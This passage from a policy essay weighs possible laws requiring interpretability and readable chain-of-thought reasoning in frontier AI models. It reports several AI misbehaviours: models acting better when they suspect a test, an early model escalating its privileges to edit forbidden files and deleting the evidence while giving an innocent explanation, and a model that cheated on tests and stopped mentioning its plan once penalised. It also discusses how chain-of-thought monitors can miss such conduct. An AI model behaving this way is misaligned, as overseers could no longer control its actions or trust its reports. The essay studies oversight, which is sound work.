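That would be valuable evidence. But if the scan detects only half of all hidden goals, the chance that the model has one after a clean result is about 5%, nearly ten times as high. A regulator would have to know the detection rate to know which case applies. Researchers can measure it on goals they planted themselves, but they have no collection of confirmed natural cases, and a goal that arises by accident in training may look quite different from a planted one.

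Amodei bets that interpretability will reliably diagnose problems in advanced models within five to ten years of 2025. Nanda is much more doubtful, but neither position supports a law today that requires a clean interpretability scan before release.

### What interpretability contributed to releases

Developers publish a system card with each major model, a document that reports its abilities, its risks and the results of safety tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, shows how researchers can use interpretability to check a safety test. The model sometimes said that it thought it was being tested, so it might have been behaving well only for the test. When researchers suppressed internal features linked to this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Its ordinary results had therefore made it look somewhat better behaved than it was, but Anthropic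 still released it.

In April 2026 Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reported a more worrying finding from the tools. An early version of the model lacked permission to edit certain files, so it found a way to run code with greater privileges and made that code delete itself afterwards. Features linked to concealment were active inside the model at the time, although its written explanation sounded innocent. Anthropic reported that such behaviour was much rarer in the final version.

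Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to a small group of vetted organisations. CSIS attributes the decision to the model's ability to find security vulnerabilities, which testers can measure without looking inside the model. The interpretability results helped Anthropic understand the model better, but they were not the reason it limited the release. The pneumonia researchers, by contrast, rejected their model because of what they could not see in it.

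These cards come from Anthropic, which believes in interpretability and employs a large team to work on it. No law required this work, and a competitor could publish a card without it.

### Keeping chains of thought readable

Reading a model's chain of thought is much easier than decoding its internal numbers. A model has to write down some of its steps on a hard problem, so a second program can scan them for signs of bad intentions. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and more than 30 colleagues from several AI companies and research groups called this a new but fragile opportunity. They asked developers to measure how well the monitoring works, publish the results in system cards and consider them when deciding whether to deploy a model.

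A model's chain of thought is an incomplete record of its reasoning. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models questions with a hint to the answer. When the models used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned doing so only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1's only 39%. The models did not need to write the hint down to use it, however, and a monitor that reads the chain of thought should do better on tasks that are too hard to solve without writing out the reasoning.

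Developers can also destroy the evidence by accident. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks, such as by making a test pass without solving the problem. The model often stated its plan openly in its chain of thought. When the researchers penalised it for writing such thoughts, it kept cheating but mostly stopped mentioning it. A law that embarrassed companies when their models' reasoning looked bad could encourage this kind of training. Korbak and colleagues therefore care about how developers train a model as well as what it writes.

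A bigger threat is a design in which the model does not write out its reasoning. In 2024 researchers at Meta described a language model that fed its internal numbers back into itself as the next step instead of turning them into a word. On some logic problems this took fewer steps than written reasoning. If such designs became clearly better, a company that kept its models' reasoning readable would fall behind, so a voluntary commitment to keep it readable might not last.

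### Three ways to write a mandate

Legislators could write an interpretability mandate in at least three ways, and each has a precedent among the older demands for explanation.

| Design | What the developer would have to do | Nearest precedent | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish how it examined the model's internals and reasoning | GDPR access rights | Paperwork |
| Evidence before release | Convince a regulator that the model has no dangerous hidden goals | FDA review | Behavioural tests instead of interpretability |
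| Limit on design | Avoid models whose reasoning nobody can read | The French ruling on self-revising algorithms and the draft Annex 22 | Redesign if there is a good substitute, otherwise pressure to weaken the rule |

#### Disclosure

Companies that lost GDPR cases kept their automated systems and improved their explanations. If a frontier developer had a general duty to describe its interpretability work, it could comply by adding a few pages to a system card, or by stating in one sentence that it had done none. The duty might also be harder to enforce than the GDPR's. A customer refused by an automated system has a reason to ask questions and complain, but no individual has a similar stake in whether a model has a hidden goal, so enforcement would depend on auditors, outside researchers and rival companies.

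A specific requirement, like the rule that US lenders must give their actual reasons for refusing credit, would be harder to meet with empty paperwork. Suppose the law required every developer to test two monitors on 200 tasks in which the model had been induced to cheat. If a monitor that reads the chain of thought caught 180 cases and one given only the model's actions caught 120, the developer would publish detection rates of 90% and 60%. If the first rate fell to 70% for the next model, outsiders would know that its reasoning had become less informative, and the developer would have to explain the change.

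Publishing such figures might lead to some redesign, as public pressure probably did at SCHUFA. The law would also have to make developers disclose whether they had trained the model on the content of its chain of thought. Otherwise a company could report few bad thoughts because it had trained the model not to write them down.

#### Evidence before release

The FDA lets companies sell opaque devices if they can show that the devices work. An AI regulator with the power to block a release would probably do the same, and Amodei's proposal already leans toward this approach. Developers would submit test results on cyberattacks and biological weapons, reports from people hired to break the safeguards, and perhaps some interpretability findings. The regulator would have no agreed standard for judging the interpretability findings, so it would base its decision on the tests.

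Relying on tests is reasonable for dangerous abilities. If experts spend weeks trying to get a model to help with a biological weapon and it cannot, an explanation adds little. Hidden goals are different, because London's argument for accepting tests assumes that the thing being tested does not react to the test. Lithium does not, but a model that can tell a test from real use might, as the Sonnet 4.5 results suggest.

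Rare failures are a second difficulty. By the same arithmetic as for flight hours, showing that a model causes a disaster in fewer than one in a million tasks requires about 3 million tasks without a disaster. A company could run that many automatically, but a popular model might perform as many real tasks in a day. The test tasks would also have to resemble real ones so closely that the model could not tell them apart.

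A regulator could instead test the interpretability tools by hiring auditors to plant hidden goals in copies of the model and asking the developer to find them, as in Anthropic's experiment. Finding nine out of ten would be a measurable result, though only for planted goals. The test might delay a release, but a permanent refusal would be unlikely because the developer could improve its tools.

The burden of proof would matter more than the wording of an interpretability requirement. When the Dutch central bank had to show that bunq's unfamiliar method failed, bunq won. European banks that need approval for capital models have been more cautious about machine learning. The FRONTIER Act is closer to the bunq case. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to show in a hearing that adequate evidence supported the order. A provisional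 order would last at most 45 days, and a final one 90 days unless renewed. If the government could not see inside a model, it would find it hard to prove that the model had a hidden goal, so under this bill a model's opacity could favour its release.

#### A limit on design

The French ruling and the draft Annex 22 restrict what kind of model an organisation may use, regardless of its test results. An equivalent rule for frontier models would ban those that do their main reasoning in hidden numerical states. Most leading models already write out a chain of thought, so developers could easily comply for now by keeping that design. The rule would mostly prevent a design change that nobody had yet committed to, so the models it affected would never be proposed.

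Requiring readable reasoning would cost more if hidden reasoning became much better. OpenAI researchers reported in December 2025 that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and is easier to monitor, but uses more computing, which they called a "monitorability tax". A developer might accept a 10% higher bill for readable reasoning but would probably lobby against a rule that doubled the bill, as drug makers did over Annex 22.

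Developers could also comply with the rule without serving its purpose. In France, an office can avoid the ban on self-revising algorithms by freezing its model after training. A frontier developer could similarly keep a model's chain of thought readable while the model did more and more of its reasoning elsewhere. To prevent this, the rule would need to include a test of whether the written reasoning affects the answer, such as changing a step and checking whether the answer changes.

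A much stricter rule could forbid the release of any model that its developer could not fully explain. No current frontier model would meet that standard, and developers have no simpler substitute. The events of June 2026 suggest that such a rule would not last long. Anthropic argued that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry, and the government began to relax its order after two weeks. Officials who imposed a standard no company could meet would face the same pressure from customers, the industry and anyone worried about foreign competitors.

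### Does the record carry over?

The older cases give good reason to expect that a vague mandate would have little effect. Organisations met vague duties to explain by writing documents, using post hoc tools or adding a human reviewer. Frontier developers have more lawyers and more influence over the rules than a regional bank does. CSIS found that the bills that became law mostly mirrored what leading companies already did. Some developers already publish interpretability results, so a law that codified current practice would require very little of them.

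Three differences could make a frontier mandate more effective than its predecessors.

Few companies develop frontier models, whereas thousands of lenders refuse credit, and their supervisors see only a fraction of the models they use. CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that only three models were above the main US size threshold in May 2026, although companies often don't disclose how much computing they use. Even if the true number is several times higher, officials could examine each model individually and ask follow-up questions, so a developer could not rely on being overlooked.

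The possible harms are also much larger. A wrongly refused loan can be put right, but the frontier laws cover events that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Officials facing such risks may act without waiting for proof, as the Commerce Department did in June. If a model passed its tests and then caused serious harm by pursuing a goal it had concealed, a government might well refuse the next one until somebody could examine its internal workings. That would be a clear case of opacity blocking a deployment, which the older record mostly lacks. But as the danger grows, governments may also become keener to have the most capable models for their own defence, and the June order ended with trusted American organisations getting access first.

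Explanations of frontier models would also serve a different purpose, which is to find hidden goals. The GDPR and Regulation B are meant to give a person reasons, and a counterfactual can do that, but it is almost useless for finding a hidden goal. A slightly wrong explanation from a lender misleads one applicant, while a developer whose scan misses a deceptive model may approve it for hundreds of millions of people. A regulator would therefore have less reason to accept the easily produced explanations that satisfied most of the earlier demands.

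This third difference also makes part of the old record more encouraging. Explanations were more useful to people with the time and training to look for faults than to people making quick decisions, and interpretability teams at AI companies look for faults. The record therefore offers the most support for a mandate that would give outside auditors the time and access to do the same, as the FRONTIER Act's verifiers might have, and the least for one that would require a paragraph in every system card.
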